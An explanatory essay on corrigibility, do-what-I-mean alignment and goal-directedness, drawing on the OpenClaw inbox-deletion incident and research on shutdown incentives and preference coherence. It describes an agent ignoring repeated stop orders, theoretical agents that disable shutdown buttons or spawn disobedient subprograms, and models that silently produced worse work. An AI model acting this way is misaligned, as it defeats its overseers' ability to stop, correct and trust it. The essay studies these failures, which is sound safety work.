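# Can corrigibility and do-what-I-mean alignment work in AI systems that are not strongly goal-directed?

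## Corrigibility, do-what-I-mean and goal-directedness

A corrigible AI system lets the people responsible for it modify it or shut it down, and does not resist, deceive or manipulate them when they try. A system with do-what-I-mean (DWIM) alignment carries out an instruction as the person giving it intended, and asks when the intention is unclear. Both properties are hard to reconcile with strong goal-directedness, because any interruption may prevent the system from achieving its goal. Some researchers therefore hope to get corrigibility and DWIM from capable systems whose goals are weak or short-lived. Others expect that capable systems' goals will not stay weak or short-lived, or would instead make accepting correction the system's goal.

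### An agent told to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was tidying her email with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks by running commands on a computer). She asked it to check an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails without her approval. Her screenshot of the conversation, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, then, in capitals, to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's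 *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

Yue attributed the deletions to what engineers call compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and when a long task fills the window, the software compresses the earlier text. Her routine had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait for approval was lost. That explains the deletions, but not why the messages Yue sent while they were under way failed to stop them. Tom's Hardware reported that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded command for this, a plain "stop", so her wording may not have triggered the command that would have halted it.

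None of this suggests an agent defending itself. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports similar lapses under controlled conditions. It tested web-browsing agents on six language models by interrupting them partway through a task with an addition, a revision or a retraction. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions, or failed to reconcile what they had already done with what the user now wanted. Further messages from the user generally improved the results, though unevenly. An agent can therefore keep running after a stop order simply because it has lost track of its instructions. Better tracking would fix that, but it would not help with the case that worries corrigibility theorists, in which an agent understands the order and has a reason to carry on.

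### What corrigibility requires

The person or group whose instructions and corrections an AI should accept is its principal; for the agent in the inbox, Yue. The standard account of what an AI owes its principal comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They start from the observation that programmers are unlikely to specify a complex goal perfectly on the first try. The programmers will need to fix their mistakes later, and a sufficiently capable system may be hard to fix without its cooperation. A corrigible agent, on their definition, meets at least four conditions:

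1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agent that it builds must be corrigible too.

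Yue's stop messages bear only on the first condition. The agent would have breached the second if it had told her it had finished deleting while it carried on. The third is more interesting because the approval rule was itself a safety measure, and it broke without anyone noticing. An agent that met this condition would have been able to detect the failure and would have told Yue about it. If the agent had handed the deletions to a second program, the fourth condition would have required that program to stop on her order as well.

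The same paper also lists five narrower requirements for an idealised agent with a literal shutdown button, which Nayebi (2026) restates as the definition of corrigibility. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, applies the word to goals instead of agents: a goal is corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goal. This matters to Hudson because training is a long series of corrections. An AI that has only partly learned the intended goal may already have an incentive to keep the partly learned version.

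Corrigibility is different from obedience. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Max Harms, a researcher who manages a fund for work on corrigibility, counts confusing the two among the field's most entrenched misunderstandings. Harms has in mind a broad disposition, which includes pointing out one's own flaws unasked and leaning towards straightforward plans. An agent that is only obedient can leave a serious fault unreported indefinitely if nobody asks about it. Corrigibility can also demand less than obedience. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, allows Claude to decline an instruction as a conscientious objector would, but not to use illegitimate means to prevent an appropriate principal from stopping an action or pausing the model.

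Harms also rejects the picture of an agent controlled so tightly that it has no choice but to submit. Soares and colleagues made the underlying argument in 2015. If programmers leave an agent with a reason to deceive them and add a penalty for deception, the agent has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of "deception" does not cover. Even if that search fails, the programmers have built something that would harm them if it succeeded. Soares and colleagues want a design in which the incentive to deceive never arises.

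Corrigibility is also not the same as sharing human values. The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, imagines an AI that hurts one random person every day, otherwise does nothing, and never interferes with anyone who wants to switch it off or modify it. This AI is corrigible but plainly bad. Conversely, in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms remarks that a perfectly aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) might scheme against its creators and escape their control so as to save more lives. Much of corrigibility's appeal comes from this independence from human values, because nobody has a full specification of them. Nayebi presents corrigibility as a more neutral target that does not need one. But a corrigible AI is only as good as the corrections it gets, and they must come in time. TurnTrout allows that an AI with no inclination to resist could still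 move too fast for anyone to correct it, as nearly happened to Yue when she ran to her computer.

### Doing what the principal means

DWIM concerns ordinary instruction-following. Seth Herd argues for it in *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*. In Herd's version, the AI uses its knowledge of human language to infer what a person meant. It then checks with the person if the estimated consequences of acting pass a threshold the person has set, or if it has conflicting models of what the person meant. Herd contrasts this with methods that infer a person's values from behaviour and then act on them. Herd thinks asking is less clumsy, and it leaves people to work out for themselves what they want.

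In the inbox case, an agent that checked consequences against a sensible threshold would have asked first, even after compaction had removed the explicit rule, because deleting a large part of someone's personal mail is hard to undo and easy to ask about. Developers already aim at something like this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, says the model should follow the letter and spirit of the instructions with the highest authority, and fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

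DWIM and corrigibility overlap because an order to stop is also an instruction, and its meaning is seldom ambiguous. An agent that does what Yue means will stop when she types "stop". Herd goes further and argues that DWIM achieves corrigibility, since the principal can change her mind as often as she likes.

That is true of an agent that acts on what the principal means now, but not of one that acts on its own estimate of what she wants overall. A version of the inbox agent with an excellent model of Yue might conclude, perhaps correctly, that she longs for an empty inbox, that she sent the stop messages in a moment of panic, and that she will be grateful tomorrow. It would then ignore her order despite understanding her intentions well, and the same skill would help it talk her out of sending another. A different agent might halt within a second of any stop message but misunderstand every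 task, archiving the urgent mail and keeping the advertisements. Yue could always correct this agent, but she would have to do so constantly.

Soares and colleagues give a darker example of the same gap. They imagine an agent whose task is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, but which is uncertain about what satisfies them. The agent has a reason to learn from people whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist if they tried to turn it off to stop the drugging, because it learns about people only as a means to an objective they cannot revise.

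### Why a goal can get in the way of correction

The reason to expect an agent to resist correction is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the argument on a slide: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (Russell (2017)). A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its own off-switch. According to an article in Scientific American, this requires no innate drive to survive, only a purpose that the machine cannot achieve once it is off. An agent has a similar incentive to prevent changes to its goals. It can understand that its programmers meant it to maximise something else and still resist the change, because it judges the change by its present goal, and by that measure the change is usually a loss.

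*No coffee if dead*, a short gloss on Russell's remark, gives two conditions the argument needs: no other measure prevents the incentive, and the agent is aware enough of its situation to connect its own shutdown with the missing coffee. The philosopher David Thorstad adds a condition about the goals themselves. Russell's robot has a single objective, but a real system might have many, including respect for what people prefer. As Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, self-preservation can serve one goal in such a set and still conflict with the set as a whole, so the conclusion depends on what the goals are and how the agent weighs them. Thorstad objects to using the argument to predict existential catastrophe, which needs much stronger premises than predicting some resistance in some settings. But the objection also applies to the milder claim, because telling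 whether an agent will resist a stop order requires knowing what kind of goal it has and how it pursues that goal.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the outcomes that a system is trying to bring about explain its choices. A strongly goal-directed system pursues outcomes over long periods, consistently across situations, and with little regard for limits that are not part of the goal. A weakly goal-directed system mostly responds to the instruction in front of it, and little carries over once that instruction is gone. Suppose that Yue revokes the agent's access to her mailbox. A weakly goal-directed agent reports that its command failed, while a strongly goal-directed one looks for a saved password or waits until access is restored. Most systems fall somewhere between these two, and finer measures exist.

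OpenClaw's looping commands that evening made it look determined. But the exchange in the screenshot lasted only minutes, and neither Willison nor Tom's Hardware describes any attempt by the agent to protect its own processes. When asked about it afterwards, the agent told Yue that she had a right to be upset and that it would make her request a permanent rule. It was probably only weakly goal-directed, and it still did not stop, so weak goals can remove a motive for resisting correction without ensuring that an agent stops when told to.

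### Three answers

The optimistic view is that corrigibility and DWIM can work in systems that are not strongly goal-directed, because weakening an AI's goals makes it easier to correct. Soares and colleagues grant that it is straightforward to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. Their problem begins when the agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the programmers or building successors without buttons. An agent with little at stake in the future has little reason to consider any of these. A reader's comment under *Claude's new constitution* makes a similar argument about current companies. The commenter reports that a number of acquaintances prefer OpenAI's strategy, summarised as making models obey orders, to Anthropic's. They think Anthropic trains its models to have long-term goals, which make it easier for an AI to conclude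 that it must subvert human oversight for the greater good. An AI that has only its current instructions would lack that motive. The commenter qualifies the argument with a "maybe", which seems about right because it compares two training strategies without data on either.

Pessimists argue that capable systems will not stay weakly goal-directed. People want agents that can finish long projects, which requires them to keep pursuing an outcome through obstacles and changes of plan. That is a good part of what strong goal-directedness means. Soares and colleagues model the advanced agent from the outset as a maximiser of expected utility, which ranks all its options by a single measure of how good the results will be. They regard a failure to make an autonomous agent corrigible as sufficient reason to abandon a project. Optimists and pessimists can agree on every step of the coffee argument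 and still disagree about whether long and difficult work requires an agent that cares how things turn out, or only one that takes a sensible next step each time.

A third group would keep the strong goal and change its content. Herd accepts that "maximize X, except if someone tells you to shut down" is very hard to build, because the exception always conflicts with X. If doing what the principal means is the main goal, there is no X for it to conflict with. Harms's version is an AI that aims to keep its principal in control. Harms hopes that even an imperfect one would help people find and repair its flaws, so that errors in training would shrink over time, but concedes that such an AI would concentrate power in whoever gives the orders. This approach doesn't need weak goals, but it makes training harder, because training must instil one particular goal and get it nearly right. Herd says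 that choosing DWIM as the goal does not address that problem.

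## What makes a system strongly goal-directed, and how to measure it

Optimists, pessimists and the researchers who would change a goal's content all describe goals as strong or weak. Strength has at least five parts, and a system can score high on one and low on another. Some parts give an AI a reason to resist correction, while others mostly affect how well it does its job. Researchers have measured several of them in language models, with mixed results.

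### Five parts of goal-directedness

Suppose a dental clinic asks an AI assistant to keep its appointment book full. The practice manager can change the assistant's instructions or switch it off.

For correction, the most important distinction is whether the assistant chooses actions for their expected outcomes or for features of the actions themselves. It might follow rules, such as reminding every patient two days ahead, offering a cancelled slot to the next person on the waiting list, and never calling before nine. Or it might do whatever it expects to fill the appointment book. Both versions would send much the same messages on an ordinary day, but the difference shows when the manager tries to shut the assistant down. The first version has no rule telling it to prevent a shutdown. The second ranks its options by how full the book will be, so it counts the shutdown as a loss if it expects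 the book to empty without it.

How far ahead the assistant looks then determines which shutdowns are a loss to it. If it cares only about today's appointments, it loses nothing when the manager replaces it tonight, though a shutdown at noon would still interfere with them. If it cares about the whole year's appointments, it loses nearly everything when it is replaced tonight.

The scope of the assistant's goals may be limited to the appointment book, or may also include the clinic's income, the patients' teeth and the health of the town. With a wider scope, more corrections affect something the assistant cares about. But a narrow scope protects the manager less than one might expect. Russell's robot cares only about fetching coffee and still has a reason to disable its off-switch. An assistant that cares only about the appointment book also gives no weight to anything it damages while managing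 it, including the manager's control over the assistant.

The assistant is consistent if it has the same aim when it writes to patients, when it reports to the manager, when it is six hours into a job, and when it starts a new session the next day. An assistant whose aims shift between conversations would struggle to carry out a plan to avoid shutdown. But this inconsistency also makes tests less informative. The manager may see it accept a stop order on Monday and still know little about how it will respond to one on Friday in the middle of a long task.

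Last, the assistant may optimise gently or hard. It can stop once the appointment book is 90% full, or go on to double-book the hygienist and ring patients at six in the morning. Hard optimisation involves a wide search through the available options, which include interfering with the off-switch. A gentle optimiser may never come across that option, but it could find it without searching hard if blocking a shutdown is easy and obvious.

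*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, divides the subject differently, into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. It also reproduces a scale of goal stability from a test by Chiappetta and Mahari. At level 0 a system only reacts. At level 1 it can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short horizon. The test counts resistance to adversarial redirection as a strength, and a clinic would want that when a patient tries to talk the assistant into cancelling someone else's appointment. But the manager needs an assistant that is easy to redirect. A corrigible system has to resist the patient and still yield to the manager, and a single stability score cannot show whether it does both.

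### Ascribing a goal and finding one

On a behavioural definition, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett did much to develop, a system has a goal if assuming it has that goal predicts what it does. A thermostat therefore has the goal of keeping a room warm. On a structural definition, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and drives its planning. A thermostat doesn't plan, so it has no goal in this sense.

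The definitions can give different answers about the dental assistant. One version might fill the appointment book by sending reminders, a habit it learned in training. Another might represent a full book as its target and work out how to reach it. The two behave alike while reminders work. If the text-message service fails, the habitual version keeps sending messages that nobody receives, while the planning version starts phoning people. A shutdown order also breaks routine, so someone who has watched the assistant only on ordinary days cannot tell how it will respond.

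In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point to two further problems with relying on behaviour alone. An agent may try hard and still fail because it lacks ability, and an agent with the wrong goals may behave well as long as good behaviour serves those goals. Structural evidence can help with both problems, but it requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside researchers usually have only for models with public weights.

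### How fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tackled the problem of ability with a behavioural measure. They asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal someone gives it:

GD = (A − B) / (C − B)

Here A is the model's average score on a task, B is the average score from acting at random, and C is the average score the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A goal-directedness (GD) of 1 means the model does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

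Nobody can observe C directly, so Everitt and colleagues inferred it from subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with a noisy instrument. The matching subtask was to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers recorded the model's errors on that subtask, then added errors sampled from this record to the true block heights in the tower task to simulate which two blocks a model with that accuracy would choose.

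The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures single blocks accurately enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A second model whose towers also average 16.2 centimetres, but which measures too poorly to do better, scores 1.

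The study tested eight models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results are dated. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the measure captures something about the models themselves.

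This mainly measures how hard a model optimises, and only for the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues did not test for goals that training might have instilled. They regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI to pursue a long-term goal by unsafe means. This is plausible, but a low score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A dental assistant that skimps on measuring blocks would probably also skimp on checking what the manager meant. An assistant that scores 1 could still stop as soon as the manager tells it to, if stopping on request is part of how it chooses its actions.

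### Looking inside an agent

Arghal and colleagues studied one agent using both behavioural and structural evidence. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grid mazes to a goal square, one move at a time and with the whole maze in view. Its moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and denser. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

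Then the researchers removed the door but left the key. The key now had no use, yet the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in games, and that the prompt's instructions did not fully suppress this association. If so, an agent can have a small extra aim that nobody specified, even when its principal writes careful instructions.

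For the structural part, the researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly and located the agent and the goal only roughly. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the reconstructed map, so many apparent lapses in goal-directedness may have come from the model's poor picture of the maze. Another probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 66% of the time (25% by chance), but it got the first five moves right only about 7% of the time (0.1% by chance). The activations therefore contain a fairly definite next step and at most a rough plan.

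It is still unclear whether those maps and plans drive the agent's behaviour, as a structural definition requires. When the researchers altered activations where the probes had read them, the agent's moves did not change.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report stronger causal evidence, from a narrower setting, in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave an open-weight coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four small programming tasks to carry out in order. In 122 of the model's attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position), they found a representation of the task the model was about to start. They could decode a matching description of the task at least 90% of the time, three tokens (word fragments) before its code began. When they transplanted the representation into a program in another language, the model usually carried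 out the same operation in that language's syntax.

How the model sustains a goal matters for correction. A model of this type cannot carry an internal state forward over long text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead keeps re-reading the task description, compares the description with what it has written so far, and does what remains. To test this, they changed what the attention heads read from the description when the model was halfway through a piece of code, and the model switched to a different sub-goal.

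An agent that works this way should be easy to correct, because whoever controls the text in front of it controls its goal, but also easy to derail. If the model behind OpenClaw works like this, the agent could no longer re-read Yue's rule about waiting for approval once compaction had removed it. However, the experiment covers only goals in the prompt. Editing a prompt would not remove a goal that training had built into the model's weights, and the models' bias toward the useless key suggests that training leaves at least some tendencies of that kind. Models of this size also did not reliably hold on to a sub-goal when they met an obstacle, so the study provides little evidence about an agent that does.

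Reading a model's written plans is an easy but unreliable substitute for looking inside it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans from games of Risk, a board game of conquest. Gemini's plans mentioned the final objective 58.5% of the time, Claude's 3.1% and GPT-5.1's 0.4%. Across all the models, turns with plans that mentioned the objective gained 5.2 territories on average and the other turns gained 4.1, so a model can evidently make steady progress towards an objective it rarely mentions.

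### Consistent preferences

Of the five parts, researchers have measured consistency the most, and the best-known result is worrying for anyone who hopes that goals will stay weak. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a set of 500 outcomes that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. If a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, no ranking of outcomes can explain its choices. Such cycles were rarer in more capable models, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes in the largest ones.

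Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model values it. The fit was better for larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. It discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, which leaves considerable weight on distant rewards. In another test, models rated futures in which their own preferences had flipped. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences, and the researchers describe this as a decline in corrigibility. They add that it does not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. They are right, since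 an AI could rate a correction as undesirable and accept it anyway.

If the trend continues and these rankings govern what models do, models will become more consistent as they scale, even if no one wants them to. Developers who want to keep their systems weakly goal-directed would have to train against this consistency or keep the other parts of goal-directedness weak.

### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences and came to a nearly opposite expectation. They split a model's errors into two components:

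error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so 0 means a model's mistakes are wholly systematic and 1 means they are wholly inconsistent. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question thirty times and the right answer is B. If every answer is C, the error is all bias. If the answers are spread across A, B, C and D, much of the error is variance. An AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal should score near 0.

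The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

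In their summary, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look like industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This would make correction easier in one way, because an agent whose errors are inconsistent has no steady wrong aim to defend and so should not put up sustained resistance when its principal switches it off. But the agent might obey a stop order in one run and miss it in the next. DWIM would be affected more, because it requires the agent to get the principal's meaning right throughout a long task.

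RobertM, in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, objects that the study's measure of incoherence is a ratio and doesn't show how capable or dangerous a model is. A model that hardly ever makes a mistake counts as highly incoherent if its variance is tiny and its bias is even smaller. In the comments under RobertM's post, one of the study's authors conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, which was whether errors repeat from one sample to the next. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the main result. It suggests that more of the possible answers may be justifiable with long chains of reasoning than with short ones. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models.

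The most important dispute for correction is about scheming. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied to RobertM that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. In a separate exchange with another commenter, RobertM argued that a schemer would look friendly and "incoherent" while it was being measured. RobertM's argument is stronger, because an agent that behaves well under test makes only honest mistakes there, and their pattern doesn't show what it would do elsewhere. The result is better evidence about agents that are not hiding anything, and the agent in Yue's inbox appeared to be one of them.

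*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* also conflict less than they seem to. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) draws most of its evidence from single-letter answers, while *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.) finds that models become less consistent the longer they work. A model may well rank outcomes consistently when asked and still act inconsistently over a long task.

### Do the preferences drive behaviour?

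Three studies from 2026 test how far the consistent rankings extend. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and then start the chosen one. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models strongly favored options by their position in the prompt, which can produce cycles by itself. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional work tasks, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because cyclical choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for describing the choices, but a model that only loses a habit of picking option A has not acquired a stronger goal. The evidence that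 coherence grows with capability is therefore thin for professional work.

In the same experiment, all 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This preference bears more directly on correction, because a corrigible agent must be willing to tell its principal things the principal would rather not hear. However, none of the questions involved the models' own faults.

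*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models to see whether each model's numerical judgments in response to different kinds of question could together come from one utility function. All six failed. In some cases, changing the kind of question reversed which of two offers a model preferred.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. The study first reproduced the consistent rankings in seven models, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then did writing and translation tasks, framed as competitions in which the best entry would bring about an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable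 from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models had room to do better.

This considerably weakens the case for alarm about the findings of *Utility Engineering*. A ranking of outcomes gives an agent a motive to resist shutdown only if the agent acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, and these models did not even write better essays to do so. One result in Zhou and Ackerman's study goes the other way. When success would fund something plainly harmful, the models did worse work, which won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. The researchers had already removed outright refusals, so the models were doing poorer work without saying so. Most people would want an AI to hold back from helping such a cause, but a principal cannot correct an agent that holds back silently, because nothing in the output shows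 that there is anything to correct.

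## Why pursuing outcomes gives an agent a reason to resist correction

So far, the case for expecting an agent to resist correction has rested on Russell's coffee robot. A small calculation makes the argument exact and shows why an obvious remedy, rewarding the agent for shutting down, is hard to get right. Two theorems extend the argument to much wider classes of agents, but a system that is not strongly goal-directed may not satisfy their assumptions.

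### A small calculation

Suppose the dental assistant pursues only one outcome, a full appointment book for next week. It assigns a value of 1 to a full book and 0 to anything else, and it is certain to fill the book if it keeps running. But there is a 0.3 probability that the practice manager will press a button that shuts it down first. The assistant can disable the button beforehand, but the time and effort this takes would reduce the value it achieves by 0.05.

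Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. Disabling it has an expected value of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so an assistant that picks the option with the highest expected value disables the button. It would do so whenever disabling the button subtracted less than 0.3.

The designers might therefore make shutdown worth something too. Suppose they add a payment to the assistant's score whenever the button shuts it down, and that the assistant can also press the button itself, again at a cost of 0.05. Its expected scores are then:

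| Payment for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

A reward of 1 works because the assistant then does best by leaving the button alone. If the reward is 1.2, the assistant switches itself off and the book stays empty.

Any compensation between about 0.83 and 1.07 would work here. If tampering reduced the agent's utility by only 0.01, the range would shrink to between 0.97 and 1.01. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent will give up utility to prevent a press if the compensation is too low and to cause one if it is too high, and that the margin for error narrows as manipulation uses up less utility. This is awkward because a more capable agent will usually lose less utility by manipulating the button.

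Rewarding an assistant too much for being shut down can also be dangerous, because it gives the assistant a reason to seek shutdown. If it cannot reach its button, it might insult patients until the manager presses it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) still defends building agents that aim at shutdown. It argues that the incentive to manipulate people is not so serious, and that such an AI would switch itself off if it escaped human control, rather than harm anyone. If that is right, too large a reward is safer than too small a one, though the assistant would still fail to fill the appointment book.

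Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the same problem in a car factory. An agent builds petrol cars until people press a button to end petrol production, and then switches to electric ones. At any step it can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven values for an electric car built after the press, and the agent refrained from lobbying only when that car was worth exactly as much as a petrol car built before the press. It lobbied to delay the press at the next lower value and to bring it forward at the next higher one.

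### Making the agent indifferent

A payment that gives the assistant no reason to disable or press the button today can stop working when the clinic's circumstances change. If the clinic takes on a second dentist and a full book becomes worth 3, an assistant with a payment of 1 expects 2.40 from leaving the button alone and 2.95 from disabling it. If many patients leave the practice and the best possible book is worth only 0.5, it expects 0.65 from leaving the button alone and 0.95 from pressing it.

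Utility indifference automatically adjusts the reward an agent gets for accepting correction. Armstrong (2010) introduced it in *Utility indifference* with the example of an AI and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns on people. An AI that loses something in the explosion has a reason to seize the detonator, but one that values the explosion exactly as highly as continuing to run would waste effort by seizing it.

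Soares and colleagues express the idea with a normal goal U_N, a shutdown goal U_S that scores how well the agent shuts down, and a correction f:

- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f if somebody does
- f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

E[…] is the value the agent expects, given the action it is considering. The first term of f compensates the agent for the value it expects without a press, and the second subtracts the score it expects under the shutdown goal. The agent therefore always expects the same total with or without a press. In the clinic, if a proper shutdown scores 0, f is 1 while a full appointment book is worth 1, and it rises to 3 when the second dentist arrives.

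This agent shuts down when someone presses the button. Until then, it acts exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and believes nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues show that acting on this belief causes serious problems.

Suppose the assistant writes a second program to phone patients, and making that program obey the button would lower the assistant's score by 0.01. Under the shutdown goal, the assistant scores −100 if the calls continue after the button is pressed. With an obedient program, it expects 0.99 whether or not anyone presses the button. With a disobedient one, it expects 1 if nobody presses. If somebody does, it scores −100 and receives a correction of 1 − (−100) = 101, for a total of 1. So it builds the disobedient program, however large the penalty. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online explainer, traces the fault to the minus sign in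 the correction, because anything that makes shutdown go worse also increases the correction. For the same reason, an agent that can rewrite its own code has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

The agent may also press its own button after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it on heads and 0 on tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. It would then expect 10 if the button isn't pressed, because that happens only on heads, and the correction would give it 10 if the button is pressed, so it builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news so that people press the button for it. According to Soares and colleagues, the version of indifference in Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, avoids the trouble with disobedient programs,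 but its agent still acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

Holtman attributes part of this negative result to the mathematical model, in which the agent's reward function is outside the world, where nothing can damage it. An agent in such a model has no reason to protect its shutdown behaviour. Holtman moved the reward function into the simulated world, changed the correction, and proved that the new agent meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in a large class of worlds. With these changes, the agent in the car factory no longer lobbied.

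But small incentives were enough to tempt the agent. In one simulation, it refused a bribe of four cars to give up its correction but accepted six. In another, it would press or disable the button if doing so raised production by 1%. For the second problem, Holtman proposes building the system so that tampering always has a downside for the agent. A large built-in penalty for changing the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but Holtman warns that an agent with too high a penalty might devote extensive resources to guarding its reward function against meteorites, or give in to implausible threats.

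Indifference removes a reason to interfere with the button, but it does not give the agent a reason to keep the button working. *Human Control* (2023) models an AI's decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself, which counts as complete only when any subagents have stopped too. The assistant with the phone program would obey, but the program would keep making calls. Soares and colleagues could not say how much of its resources an agent should use to prevent this. An agent that must preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else may use up its resources repeatedly checking that it can still stop.

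### Thornley's theorem

Soares and colleagues consider agents that maximise a utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a result about a wider class. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and these actions change only how likely a press is. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
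2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and uses its predictions to work out what each action would lead to.
3. It does not mind tampering as such. If two courses of events differ only in whether it tried to tamper with the button, it finds them equally good.
4. It does not care how probability is divided between prospects that it finds equally good.
5. If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
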